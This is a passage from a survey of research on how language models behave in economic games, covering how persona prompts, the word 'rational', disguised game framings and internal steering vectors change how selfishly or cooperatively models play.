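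Results from repeated games are very different. Affonso tested 25 models with no system prompt on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game. The models' scores were much closer on coordinating with a partner and reasoning several steps ahead, so differences in ability probably don't explain the gap in cooperation.

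The models didn't all face the same opponents, though. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played one another as well as scripted strategies such as "always defect". Nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, played only the scripted strategies, once per combination of game and opponent. By Affonso's counts, Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move in 72% of rounds and GPT-5 Nano in 31%, partly because of how each had treated its opponents. A fairer comparison is how often each model cooperated after its opponent had, which was 93% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 2% for GPT-5 Nano.

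In a ten-round game, a self-interested player may cooperate for nine rounds to keep its partner cooperating, so a high overall cooperation rate is weak evidence of its motive. The tenth round is more informative because the partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, as a far-sighted selfish player might. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it failed to reason that defecting in the final round would go unpunished.

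Baselines also change quickly between model versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Over roughly the same period, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash series.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (October 2026) found another reversal in the centipede game. Two players take turns either passing, which lets the pot grow, or taking the larger share, which ends the game. If both players maximize their own payoffs and can foresee each other's moves, the first player takes immediately. GPT-5.1 tended to cooperate by passing, but GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the larger share from the third decision onward. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have been correcting for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people too readily.

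GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B took almost every time at most decision points, which looks highly rational, but each had less than a 23% chance of passing the study's test questions. A model can match the game-theoretic prediction without understanding the game, so a persona that moves a model toward that prediction hasn't necessarily improved its reasoning. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so testing a persona on a current one requires measuring the baseline again.

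### "AI" as a description of the opponent

Telling a model that its opponents are AIs can change its choices as much as a persona might. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models to pick a number from 0 to 100, with the prize going to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

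Each model played 50 times against humans, 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you". Kim found that 21 of the 28 models played clearly differently against humans than against AIs. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs.

Calling the opponent an "AI" therefore does seem to give the opponent a rational persona. Most of the models apparently assumed that AIs would follow the argument further than people would. Kim interprets the gap as a strong prior belief in human inferiority, but a guess of about 20 is sensible against people, because Affonso puts the typical human guess in a first round at around 37, and two-thirds of that is about 25.

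Kim also concludes that the 21 models have "self-awareness" and rank themselves as more rational than other AIs. The paper's own distinctions don't support the "self-awareness" label. Its introduction separates self-modeling from a general stereotype about AIs. Self-modeling should appear as a difference between a model's responses to "other AI models" and "AI models like you". But the classification counts a model as self-aware even if it responds identically to both descriptions, so a model that had only learned from its training text that computers are logical would also qualify.

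Models guessed only slightly lower against AIs like themselves than against other AIs, the difference that should reveal self-modeling. Across the 21 models, the median gap was 0 and the mean gap was 1.15 points. Only eight models had a lower median guess against AIs like themselves, but twelve others already had a median of 0 against other AIs and couldn't go lower. In Kim's favor, 20 of the 21 had at least a slightly lower average guess when the prompt added "like you". That could mean the models expected similar players to reason as they did, which is some evidence of self-modeling but doesn't require them to consider themselves superior. Kim says the measure concerns behavior, not consciousness, and the results may depend on the exact wording.

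The ultimatum game results mostly suggest that models become less selfish when the prompt casts them as AI players. Araujo and Uhlig found that DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and both Llama models offered more when they played for themselves than when they advised a human. Four of the six models offered less to an AI responder than to a human one, which would make sense if an AI would accept any positive sum, but Gemma 3 offered the AI about 24 percentage points more.

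## Personas told to care only about their own payoff

Researchers have asked models to be selfish without using the word "rational", by stating a goal ("You only care about your own payoff"), naming a trait ("selfish") or describing a character, such as a ruthless trader. Models usually give and cooperate less with all three kinds of prompt. They come closest to maximizing their own payoff when the prompt states that goal directly and the choice is simple.

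### A goal in one sentence

Horton and colleagues tested one-sentence goals in six dictator games from a 2002 study by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In these games, the dictator chooses between two fixed allocations rather than deciding freely how to split a sum. The self-interested persona was "You only care about your own payoff". The efficient persona was "You only care about the total payoff of both players", and the inequity-averse persona was "You only care about fairness between players".

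Suppose the dictator can take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave the other player 700. A self-interested dictator takes the 600. An efficient one takes the 500, because the payoffs then add up to 1,200 instead of 900. An inequity-averse one also takes the 500, because the gap between the players is 200 instead of 300.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model played each game 100 times under each condition. With no persona, Llama tended to make the selfish choice, while the other three tended to choose the larger total. With a persona, all four followed the stated goal almost perfectly. The main exception was a game where the more equal allocation is spiteful. No human participant chose that allocation, and DeepSeek and Llama failed to choose it even when given an inequity-averse persona.

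Models haven't always followed such instructions. The 2023 version of the experiment used GPT-3 models, and *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) reports that the personas made a difference only in the newer ones. The games also made the instructions easy for the later models to follow, because a self-interested dictator only had to compare two numbers and the other player couldn't respond.

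Most people don't play like any one of these personas. Horton and colleagues fitted mixtures of personas to human choices, and self-interested agents made up 51% to 56% of each mixture, depending on the language model. Efficient agents made up nearly all the rest, and only the GPT-4o mixture included inequity-averse agents, at 10%.

### The ruthless equities trader

Phelps and Russell gave the models characters to play instead of only stating a goal. They tested three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, so their results are mainly of historical interest. They wrote three personas for each of five groups and created 450 simulated participants by varying details such as capitalization and the labels of the choices. They report 32,400 observations.

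The participants played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. The averages below come from the preprint of Phelps and Russell (2024), *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*. The dictator game score reflects how much the dictator donated.

| Group | One of its three personas | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | "selfless philanthropist" | 67% | 44% |
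| Cooperative | "diplomatic negotiator" | 62% | 38% |
| Control | "helpful assistant" | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | "shrewd businessperson" | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | "ruthless equities trader" | 34% | 3% |

The trader's prompt includes a character trait, "the thrill of outsmarting others", as well as the goal of personal gain. Another persona in the same group is an athlete who wants to win no matter what. A competitor might give up money to stay ahead of a partner, while someone who wants only money doesn't care how much the partner earns. When the trader defects, the model could be pursuing gain or imitating the ruthless traders in its training text.

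The game instructions also told every participant, including the philanthropist, that the object was to earn as much money as possible or, in the dictator game, to earn money for themselves. The control group therefore wasn't neutral, which may be partly why it donated so little.

A player who cared only about money would have cooperated in many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, so the selfish group's 41% cooperation rate is not necessarily a failure to follow the prompt. Each player earned $5 in a round if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $7 and the other earned nothing. Two of the four scripted partners played tit-for-tat, copying the participant's previous move. Against a tit-for-tat partner that starts by cooperating, defecting in all six rounds earns $22 and cooperating in all six earns $30. Cooperating for five rounds and then defecting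 earns the most, $32.

The same plan is best against a tit-for-tat partner that starts by defecting. The remaining partners either always cooperated or always defected, and always defecting gives the highest payoff against both. A selfish player who knew each partner's strategy would therefore cooperate in about 42% of rounds overall.

That figure matches the selfish group's average only by coincidence. With the latest of the three GPT-3.5 versions, the selfish participants' cooperation didn't vary significantly with the partner's strategy. With the two earlier versions, they cooperated more with unconditional cooperators than with unconditional defectors, although a player trying to earn the most money would have exploited the cooperators. In the dictator game, where the recipient can't respond, the selfish group gave away almost nothing.

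### Selfish players who still send money

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard to play the trust game as selfish or unselfish people, using the chatbots' public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. The sender and the receiver each started with 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the receiver got three times the amount sent. The table gives the selfish players' average choices in a single-round game and in the first round of a six-round game. The amount returned is a share of all the points the receiver held.

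| Selfish player | Sent, single round | Sent, six-round game | Returned, single round | Returned, six-round game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 35% | 7% | 19% |
| Claude | 20% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Bard | 49% | 52% | 17% | 9% |

With no persona, each chatbot sent about half its points in the single-round game. The selfish persona more than halved that amount for ChatGPT-4 and Claude but barely affected Bard.

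A selfish sender may send money in the hope of a profit, but that doesn't justify ChatGPT-4 sending 23%, because each chatbot played against itself and so its selfish sender faced a selfish receiver. At a return rate of 7%, a sender who gave 4 points would get back about 1.7, and one who gave all 12 would get back about 3.4. Only Claude as receiver played exactly like *Homo economicus*, returning nothing.

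In ordinary usage, a selfish person cares less about others than most people do, but may still care about them a little. Ou and colleagues compared the selfish chatbots with human participants who had given away less than a tenth of their money in a dictator game. Those people still sent about half their points in the trust game, so 23% is somewhat low if ChatGPT-4 was imitating a selfish person.

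The method may also have raised the figure. The researchers had each chatbot play 30 single-round games per request, which may have encouraged varied answers, and had it play without a persona before asking for a selfish persona. ChatGPT-4's choices did vary. The smallest positive amount was a third of the points, so an average of 23% means it sent nothing in at least three games out of ten.

Claude's choices in the longer games are harder to explain. It sent 66% in the six-round game, about as much as with no persona, but only 18% in a version with a one-in-six chance of ending after each round. (In some other experiments, the word "selfish" has even raised cooperation.) Still, changing the persona shifted the amounts sent and returned 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching chatbots did.

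### Greedy proposers

In the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer has to offer enough to avoid rejection, while a selfish responder in a single round should accept any offer.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) assigned greedy, fair or selfless beliefs to both players in 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The players had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10. Greedy proposers received 60% to 64% of the money on average. The researchers had expected at least 70%, based on studies of people.

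Part of this gap may come from bargaining, because the 70% benchmark was for opening proposals and the 60–64% was what proposers settled for. But greedy proposers also opened further from their benchmark than fair proposers did from an equal split. Greedy proposers opened with a strategy labeled greedy or very greedy in 896 of 899 games, so the models clearly chose the kind of strategy the persona called for but carried it out mildly. An October 2026 correction to the paper strengthened this conclusion by removing comparisons that had no data.

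Yadav and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative limits how greedily they can play, but they didn't test this by comparing the models with versions that lacked such training.

Yadav and colleagues counted accepting the first offer as economically rational, but with five rounds, a responder who cares only about money might do better by rejecting a low first offer and waiting for a better one. Such a responder has to accept any positive amount only in the final round.

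*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) used a single round and varied the persona's selfishness across five levels. The levels were based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of the tendency to put one's own interests first at others' expense. They ranged from a persona that prioritized fairness and cooperation to one that "ruthlessly" pursued its own interests. Proposers had €40 and could offer an equal split or keep €32 and leave the responder €8.

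Across 17 open-weight models, the share of proposers who offered the equal split fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest. Among people, it fell less steeply, from 90% to 34%. The unequal offer earned about €25.60 on average, compared with €20 for an equal split, because responders playing as these personas accepted it about 80% of the time.

### Responders who enjoy others' suffering

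The responders' choices changed much less. Acceptance of the €8 rose from 69% at the lowest level to 92% at the middle one, then fell to 75% at the highest. A responder who cared only about money would always accept, so the most ruthless personas maximized their payoff less often than the moderate ones.

Ferraz and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models resist extreme selfishness. Another possible explanation is the wording of the persona, which at the highest level included a willingness to harm others and possible "satisfaction from the suffering of others". A responder this spiteful could willingly give up €8 to deprive the proposer of €32. People with high scores on the Dark Factor also rejected the unequal split more often.

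Results from a second set of prompts fit this explanation. For five of the models, Ferraz and colleagues replaced the general descriptions with ones that connected each level to the game, telling the most ruthless responders that punishment had no value and €8 was better than nothing. The correlation between the persona's level and acceptance changed from −0.29 to +0.46. But these prompts practically gave the models the answer, so the result shows that a model can follow a clearly stated payoff goal, not that it would work out the goal's implications on its own.

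The responders' written reasons changed even when their choices didn't. The share of justifications that mentioned "fairness" fell from 89% at the lowest level to 9% at the highest, with a similar pattern for proposers and responders. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the persona changed the models' language but not their motivation. But a kind person and a selfish one can accept the same €8 for different reasons, so an unchanged choice doesn't prove that the motivation stayed the same. Five of the models accepted every offer at every level, so a selfish persona couldn't have raised their acceptance rates.

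### What one adjective changes inside a model

Zhang and colleagues compared a "generous" decision maker with a "selfish" one. This one-word contrast isolates the effect of a trait better than these character descriptions do. The researchers also sorted the 2,048 internal features behind the contrast by function.

They gave the model 90 questions that call for fairly direct judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, and 90 that need several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic problems. They labeled 327 features as more active on the direct questions and 328 as more active on the reasoning questions. Swapping these 655 features between the two conditions had almost the same effect as swapping all 2,048, and most of that effect came from the reasoning features. Under the "generous" prompt, swapping the reasoning features caused the 10.3-point drop in gifts described earlier, which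 was more than a third of the gap between the prompts. Swapping the direct-judgment features cut gifts by only 1 point. The reverse swap under the "selfish" prompt raised gifts.

The researchers also checked which words each feature made the model more likely to write. Some promoted words about dividing money, such as "zero" and "minimal" or "split" and "equal", while others promoted emotional words, such as "hate" and "fun". Changing the features about dividing money substantially changed the gifts, but changing the emotional ones had little effect. In this model, the word "selfish" seems to affect gifts mainly through features about how to divide the money rather than through hostile feeling.

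These features could represent something narrower than selfishness, because "zero" and "50" are also possible answers to the dictator game. Zhang and colleagues built a control vector from the features, and using it to push the model toward "selfish" lowered contributions to a public good, offers in the ultimatum game, and the minimum that responders would accept. But in each of these games, the self-interested answer is a lower number. The vector didn't affect unrelated number puzzles, which suggests that it doesn't simply make all numbers smaller, but it could still favor small amounts in questions about money. Asking how much the model wants to keep would test this, since a selfish answer would then be a higher number.

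### Obedience and the model's own dispositions

If a model keeps the money when told to be selfish, this shows that it can work out what the instruction calls for and will act on it, but shows little about how it would act without the instruction. In the experiment by Horton and colleagues, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o made different choices without a persona but nearly the same choices when told to care only about their own payoff. Their choices under that instruction therefore don't show which model was more selfish by default.

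It is more informative when a model told to be selfish still gives money away, but this has several possible explanations. Training may have given the model a tendency to share, or the model may interpret "selfish" loosely. In games where the other player can respond, giving may also be a good strategy. Researchers could narrow these down with a dictator game, where the other player can't respond, by telling a model to care only about its own payoff and comparing how much it gives before and after the training that makes it a helpful assistant. If it gave more after training, and still understood the game, a trained tendency to share would be the most likely explanation.

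Zhang and colleagues made Llama play more selfishly by changing its internal state, without a persona in the prompt. This shows that the model has internal mechanisms for selfish play. But they derived the change from persona prompts and imposed it themselves, so the result doesn't show how much the model uses those mechanisms by default.

How strongly a model follows a persona may matter more to a developer than how it behaves by default. In a smaller test, Ferraz and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 personas with five levels of selfishness. Both models always offered an equal split at the two least selfish levels and never at the other three, even though the middle level described someone who balances their own interests with those of others. A developer who asks for a moderately self-interested negotiator could therefore get one that takes the larger share every time.

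## Whether models read "rational" as "selfish"

Strictly speaking, a model told to be rational but given no goal only has to make consistent choices. If it then keeps more money for itself, it has added self-interest as a goal. Several experiments suggest that models associate rationality with self-interest. But researchers rarely test the word "rational" on its own, and the most detailed study contrasts it with fairness instead of with a neutral prompt.

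### Ten models divide a pot

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Federal Reserve, describe that study in *What Do LLMs Want?* They gave ten open-weight models an unusual dictator game in which the recipient could reject the offer, but the dictator would then keep the whole pot. The dictator therefore never gained financially by offering money. In one version the model divided the pot with the user, in another it played as "Player A", and in a third it advised Player A. The table shows the average offers implied by the researchers' regressions when the model didn't have to explain its choice.

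| Model | Dividing with the user | Playing as Player A | Advising Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16% | 44% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 51% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 45% | 1% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 47% | 35% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 44% | 30% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 45% | 52% |
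| OLMo 2 | 51% | 54% | 53% |

Three models gave about half when they played as Player A but recommended giving almost nothing when they advised Player A. Cook and colleagues attribute such differences to the change in perspective. But the adviser's prompt also included a reminder that Player A wanted "the highest possible number of points", so the drop may come mostly from the stated goal rather than the adviser's role.

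Gemma 3 gave nothing in any version, but it didn't answer zero to every question. In a "pie game", where the other player chooses which share to take, a self-interested player should divide the pot equally, and Gemma 3 came within about five percentage points of an equal split.

None of these prompts called the model rational, but Gemma 3 used the word when asked to justify its offer: "My strategy is based on rational self-interest, assuming you are also rational." This is the most direct sign that a model links rationality with selfishness, although a justification written alongside an answer may not describe what produced the answer.

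Gemma 3's justification also relied on a bet that the other player would accept something over nothing. That reasoning fits the ultimatum game, but in this game a rejection would not have reduced Gemma 3's payoff. Phi 4's response made the same mistake and reached the opposite conclusion, defending an offer of 40% partly because people commonly accept offers of that size. Some of the generous offers in the table may therefore have been attempts to avoid rejection.

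### How much the models dislike inequality

Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr-Schmidt utility function to these offers, but they swap its usual letters and report logarithms. Their estimates need converting before they can be compared with estimates in the usual notation. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) uses that notation, in which α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. Cook and colleagues' α of 0.394 for Phi 4 therefore corresponds to a β of *e*^0.394, or about 1.48, in *LLM economicus?*'s notation.

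After conversion, the weight on being ahead ranges from about 1.5 to 3.7 in eight models and is 0.17 in Llama 4 Maverick. The weight on being behind ranges from 1.1 to 3.3. Cook and colleagues cite human averages that convert to 0.42 and 0.49. They conclude that every model they could fit, except Maverick, shows notably more aversion to inequality than people typically do. They couldn't fit Gemma 3 because its answer never varied.

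However, the offers don't determine how large these weights are. In the fitted model, the probability of offering a share *p* is proportional to exp(*U*/λ), where *U* is the Fehr-Schmidt utility and λ sets how random the choices are. If α is the weight on getting less than the other player and β is the weight on getting more, *U* changes by 2β − 1 per unit of *p* below an equal split and falls by 1 + 2α per unit above it. The probabilities therefore depend only on the ratios (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, which aren't enough to determine α, β and λ separately. For Phi 4, the published estimates are β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and λ = 0.31. Halving λ and using β = 0.99 and α = 0.66 would give every offer the same probability as the published estimates do.

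Part of the conclusion still holds. If offers become more likely as they approach an equal split from below, β must exceed 0.5. Both human averages are below that. Eight models therefore seem to dislike being ahead more than people typically do, but by an unknown amount. The offers provide little evidence about how much the models dislike being behind.

Ross and colleagues had more evidence because the models they tested also played the responder in the ultimatum game, where rejecting a low offer reveals α. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and they were generally more averse to being ahead, and less averse to being behind, than people are.

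### The same choice as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues then disguised the dictator game. In one version, a currency trader can offer to sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount of *p*. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The trader does best by offering no discount, just as the dictator did best by giving nothing in the original game.

Both Llama 4 models now recommended no discount, as did Gemma 3. OLMo 2, which had given away about half the pot, recommended a discount below 10%. Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguise works partly by increasing the social distance between the players. The models' written reasoning also suggests that the disguise makes them rely less on what they know about research on these games, in which people often share.

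The results depended on the details of the story, though. When the prompt described selling leftover yen to an acquaintance, Phi 4 still recommended a discount of about 53%. Gemma 3 suggested or predicted a rent cut of about 12% or 13% in two stories about a landlord, although it had given nothing in the plain dictator game.

The currency version shows that a model can choose the payoff-maximizing answer without a prompt that calls it rational or selfish. But the story also turns a gift into a discount and makes the decision-maker a trader, whose job is to make money. Either a change in the model's goal or a change in what it treats as normal for the situation could explain the answer.

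Disguising a game doesn't always have such a large effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented their public goods game as a community project in which members made investments. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.8 of its 20 tokens, compared with 18.7 in the original game. The share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, but o1-mini still contributed far less than Llama. The two experiments also pushed the models in different directions, because a community project suggests cooperation and a currency trade suggests profit.

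### From "fair and equitable" to "rationally optimizing"

The closest that Cook and colleagues come to testing the word "rational" is a control vector, which they built as follows.

1. They wrote pairs of prompts about the currency trade that differed by only a few words. In one pair, the system prompt was either "You are a rationally optimizing agent" or "You are a fair and equitable agent". Other pairs used similar phrases, sometimes in the user's message.
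2. They subtracted the model's internal state under the "fair" prompt from its state under the "rational" prompt to get the vector, Δ.
3. They added Δ at several strengths while the model played the plain dictator game or the currency version, and sampled about 100 answers at each strength. Positive values pushed the model toward "rational" and negative values toward "fair".

In the dictator game, positive values generally moved offers toward zero and negative values moved them toward half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when the researchers pushed it hard enough toward "fair". The shifts in the currency trade were slight, probably because the models already recommended very small discounts.

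The vector came from prompts about currency trading but changed how models divided a pot of money, so it captured more than a response specific to trading. The change also shows that the internal difference between the two descriptions affects how much a model gives away. Zhang and colleagues had found much the same with "generous" and "selfish", but "rationally optimizing", unlike those words, doesn't refer to anyone's interests.

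This still doesn't show that "rational" alone makes a model selfish. Suppose *r*, *f* and *n* are the model's internal states under a rational, a fair and a neutral prompt. The vector is

Δ = *r* − *f* = (*r* − *n*) − (*f* − *n*).

If the word "rational" had no effect, *r* would equal *n* and the vector would be −(*f* − *n*), the reverse of the push toward fairness. Adding it could still lower offers, but the whole effect would come from the word "fair". Separating the effects of the two words requires a neutral comparison.

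The vector also partly reflects the researchers' own decision to treat rationality as self-interest, because they chose the prompt pairs to contrast self-interest with fairness. They describe the first prompt in each pair as emphasizing "self-interested or rationally optimizing preferences", and a footnote explains that they use "rational optimizing" and "rational optimizing/self-interested" for the same kind of agent. They don't report how "You are a rationally optimizing agent" affects dictator offers when used as an ordinary persona prompt.

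### Personas with jobs and hometowns

Cook and colleagues tested ordinary persona prompts, but these described fictional Americans, not rational agents. The 60 profiles came from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas dataset and included details such as age, education, occupation and city. One described a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas, Georgia, with "Southern charm".

In a regression, the persona and its place in the prompt explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, although the paper's text gives 69%. They explained between 0.9% and 5.6% in the six other models reported. Cook and colleagues conclude that personas have less effect than disguising the game or using a control vector.

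The low percentages mean that different personas led to similar offers, but all the personas could still have shifted a model's offers by the same amount compared with having no persona. Gemma 3, for example, gave nothing without a persona and usually gave something with one, so merely describing a person made it less selfish.

In one example closer to a rational-agent persona, Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree and strong analytical skills. The model still shared, offering 45%, but the analytical character changed how it justified the offer, which it explained in terms of risks, benefits and professional values.

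### Consistency in a job search

A second experiment in *What Do LLMs Want?* separates consistency from selfishness. The model plays an unemployed worker who each day receives a benefit and a job offer at a stated wage. It can accept the job permanently or wait for a better one. The basic prompt tells it to maximize its lifetime income, and two other prompts describe the same problem as a sale in a market. A consistent worker rejects wages below some cutoff and accepts wages above it.

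Cook and colleagues could estimate a cutoff in 1,080 cases for Gemma 3, which gave nothing away in the dictator game, and in 1,029 cases for Phi 4, which gave away about half. Gemma 3 was therefore only slightly more consistent. The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 gave away less than the original when dividing the pot with the user, but they had usable cutoffs in only 758 and 618 cases. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost any wage and had usable cutoffs in 134 cases.

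The cutoffs also show how much a model values future income. On a scale where 1 means valuing tomorrow's money as much as today's, most averages were between 0.2 and 0.8, well below usual estimates for people. Steering was less reliable here. A control vector for risk tolerance changed Phi 4's patience over a wide range but didn't affect Gemma 3's, and personas explained at most 6.2% of the variation in any model. Methods that reliably change how a model splits money may therefore fail on a longer problem.

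### Prompts against internal steering

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared persona prompts with internal steering in Llama-3.3-70B. The model chose between 50 tokens for certain and a gamble with an even chance of *n* tokens or nothing. An agent that maximizes its expected tokens should switch to the gamble once *n* exceeds 100. Without a persona, the model switched at about 125.

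Telling the model to be "barely risky" had no effect. Telling it to be "slightly risky" made it give up a certain 50 tokens to gamble for a prize of only 20 to 25, worth at most 12.5 on average. Boosting risk-related features inside the model had a more gradual effect. The model switched to the gamble when the prize reached about 75 tokens at one strength, and 65 to 70 at a higher one. Using a direction learned from the model's own risky and safe choices, the researchers could set this switching point almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about two.

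The personas in the Federal Reserve study probably had weaker effects because their prompts were less directly related to the behavior being measured. A secretary's biography gives little information about how she would divide a pot of money, while "slightly risky" describes the very trait that the game measures. "Rational" is in between, because it describes a trait without specifying the goal.

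Prompts had a smoother effect in the ultimatum game. As responder, the model normally accepted offers above about 30 of 100 tokens. An altruistic persona made it accept offers as low as 10. When Fan and colleagues instead gave the model worked examples and varied how many showed the offer being accepted, its acceptance threshold moved gradually between about 10 and 40.

Fan and colleagues count accepting low offers as altruism. But a payoff maximizer would accept them too, so this measure couldn't show whether a "rational" persona makes a model more selfish.

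### Prompts that use the word "rational"

Some experiments put "rational" in the prompt, but usually with a definition or a goal attached. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asked models to answer as "a rational investor who makes decisions using the 'expected utility' framework", which weights each outcome's value by its probability. The instruction tended to reduce the models' biases on questions about preferences and beliefs. Here "rational" meant consistent, and the prompt didn't specify whether the investor was generous.

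A persona can also change what a model prefers without changing how consistently it chooses. Wang and colleagues had four models make 25 budget decisions in a row, in which each model divided points either between two risky accounts or between itself and someone else. They scored each set of choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means some utility function fits all of them. None of the 14 personas, which included a mathematician, significantly changed the score in any of 112 comparisons, although the same personas often changed choices in games. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already scored 0.99 or more, so they had almost no room to improve, but Llama-3.1-8B had more, scoring about 0.95 on the risky accounts.

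Economic terms alone can also fail to produce the intended behavior. When Ross and colleagues told GPT-4 not to be averse to risk, its choices between gains barely changed, and with losses it became more cautious. A single worked example changed its behavior more reliably than the term did. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) uses the strongest wording. Its system prompt began "You are a rational agent playing a strategic game for real payoffs" and told the model to maximize its own cumulative payoff. The description of the prisoner's dilemma also stated that both players defect in the Nash equilibrium. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself.

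When the models had to answer in one word, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while the smaller Llama-3-8B cooperated about 2% of the time. When the models reasoned step by step first, cooperation fell to almost zero in Llama-3-70B, about 22% in Qwen2.5-32B and about 15% in Qwen2.5-72B. The step-by-step figures are approximate because the paper reports distance from the Nash equilibrium, and that distance is about twice the cooperation rate when both players behave alike.

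Cooperating with a copy wasn't necessarily irrational, but the models don't seem to have worked this out from the payoffs. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square" and presented the game as a neutral task, cooperation in the three larger models fell to between 36% and 52%. It had stayed at 89% or more in neutral versions that kept the names "Cooperate" and "Defect", even after the researchers rescaled the payoffs. The action names apparently mattered more than the instruction to be rational, but every model received that instruction, so the experiment doesn't show what it changed.

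Some researchers nevertheless treat the effect of "rational" as established. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, write that models reject low ultimatum offers unless explicitly told to act as "purely rational maximizers". They attribute this to multiple studies but don't cite any. "Maximizer" also implies a goal that "rational" doesn't. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, a 2025 paper on simulating human players, describes a related result by Kitadai and colleagues, though it concerns the goal given to the model rather than the word "rational". Their simulated ultimatum games came closer to human play when the researchers stated the payment but left out the instruction to maximize profit.

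A clean test would use the dictator game and change one word at a time. One group of prompts would begin "You are an agent" and another "You are a rational agent". If the second group gives less, the model is treating "rational" as implying self-interest. Two further groups could be told to be rational and to care only about their own payoff, or to be rational and to care only about the total. If the model treats "rational" as meaning only "consistent", adding the word to a stated goal should make choices follow that goal more closely, and equally so for selfish and generous goals. Researchers should also test "logical", "perfectly rational" and "game theorist" separately, since a model told to act as a game theorist might give the textbook answer without adopting self-interest as a goal.

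### Economic wording and people

People also respond to economic language, so models could plausibly have learned to link "rational" with "selfish" from human writing. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under two names. Roughly two-thirds cooperated at first in the "Community Game", compared with about a third in the "Wall Street Game".

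*Self-interested behaviour as a social norm* (2020) describes a larger experiment with participants from the London School of Economics and an online platform. They played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, supposedly against a new person each time but actually against a computer that chose at random. Participants who read a description of the game in individualist terms defected more than those who read one in collectivist terms. This difference was about as large as the one between participants with and without a background in economics.

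In *The Bedside Manner of Homo Economicus* (2012), Andrew Molinsky, Adam Grant and Joshua Margolis found a similar effect on compassion. People they had prompted to think in economic terms showed less of it when they had to give someone bad news. The researchers linked this to weaker empathy and to a belief that showing emotion would be unprofessional.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the word "rational" either. A name like "Wall Street" also changes what players expect from each other, and a player who expects a partner to defect may defect in self-defense.

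## When persona instructions fail or reverse

Telling a model to be selfish sometimes makes it cooperate more. The personas that worked as intended mostly stated a goal, such as caring only about one's own payoff, in games where the self-interested option was obvious. When a persona only names a trait, the model has to infer which option fits that trait, and it may choose the opposite of what the researcher intended.

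### "You are selfish" at ten payoff scales

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Han, Huynh and colleagues had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each against a copy of itself. Each player's prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and neither player saw the other's persona. Each model played ten games for every combination of the four possible persona pairings, five languages and ten payoff scales, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

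The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told players to keep their total penalty as low as possible. The table shows a player's own penalty in each round of the basic version.

| | Other player chooses Option A | Other player chooses Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Option A | 6 | 0 |
| Player chooses Option B | 10 | 2 |

Option A, which always gives the player a lower penalty, is defection, and Option B is cooperation.

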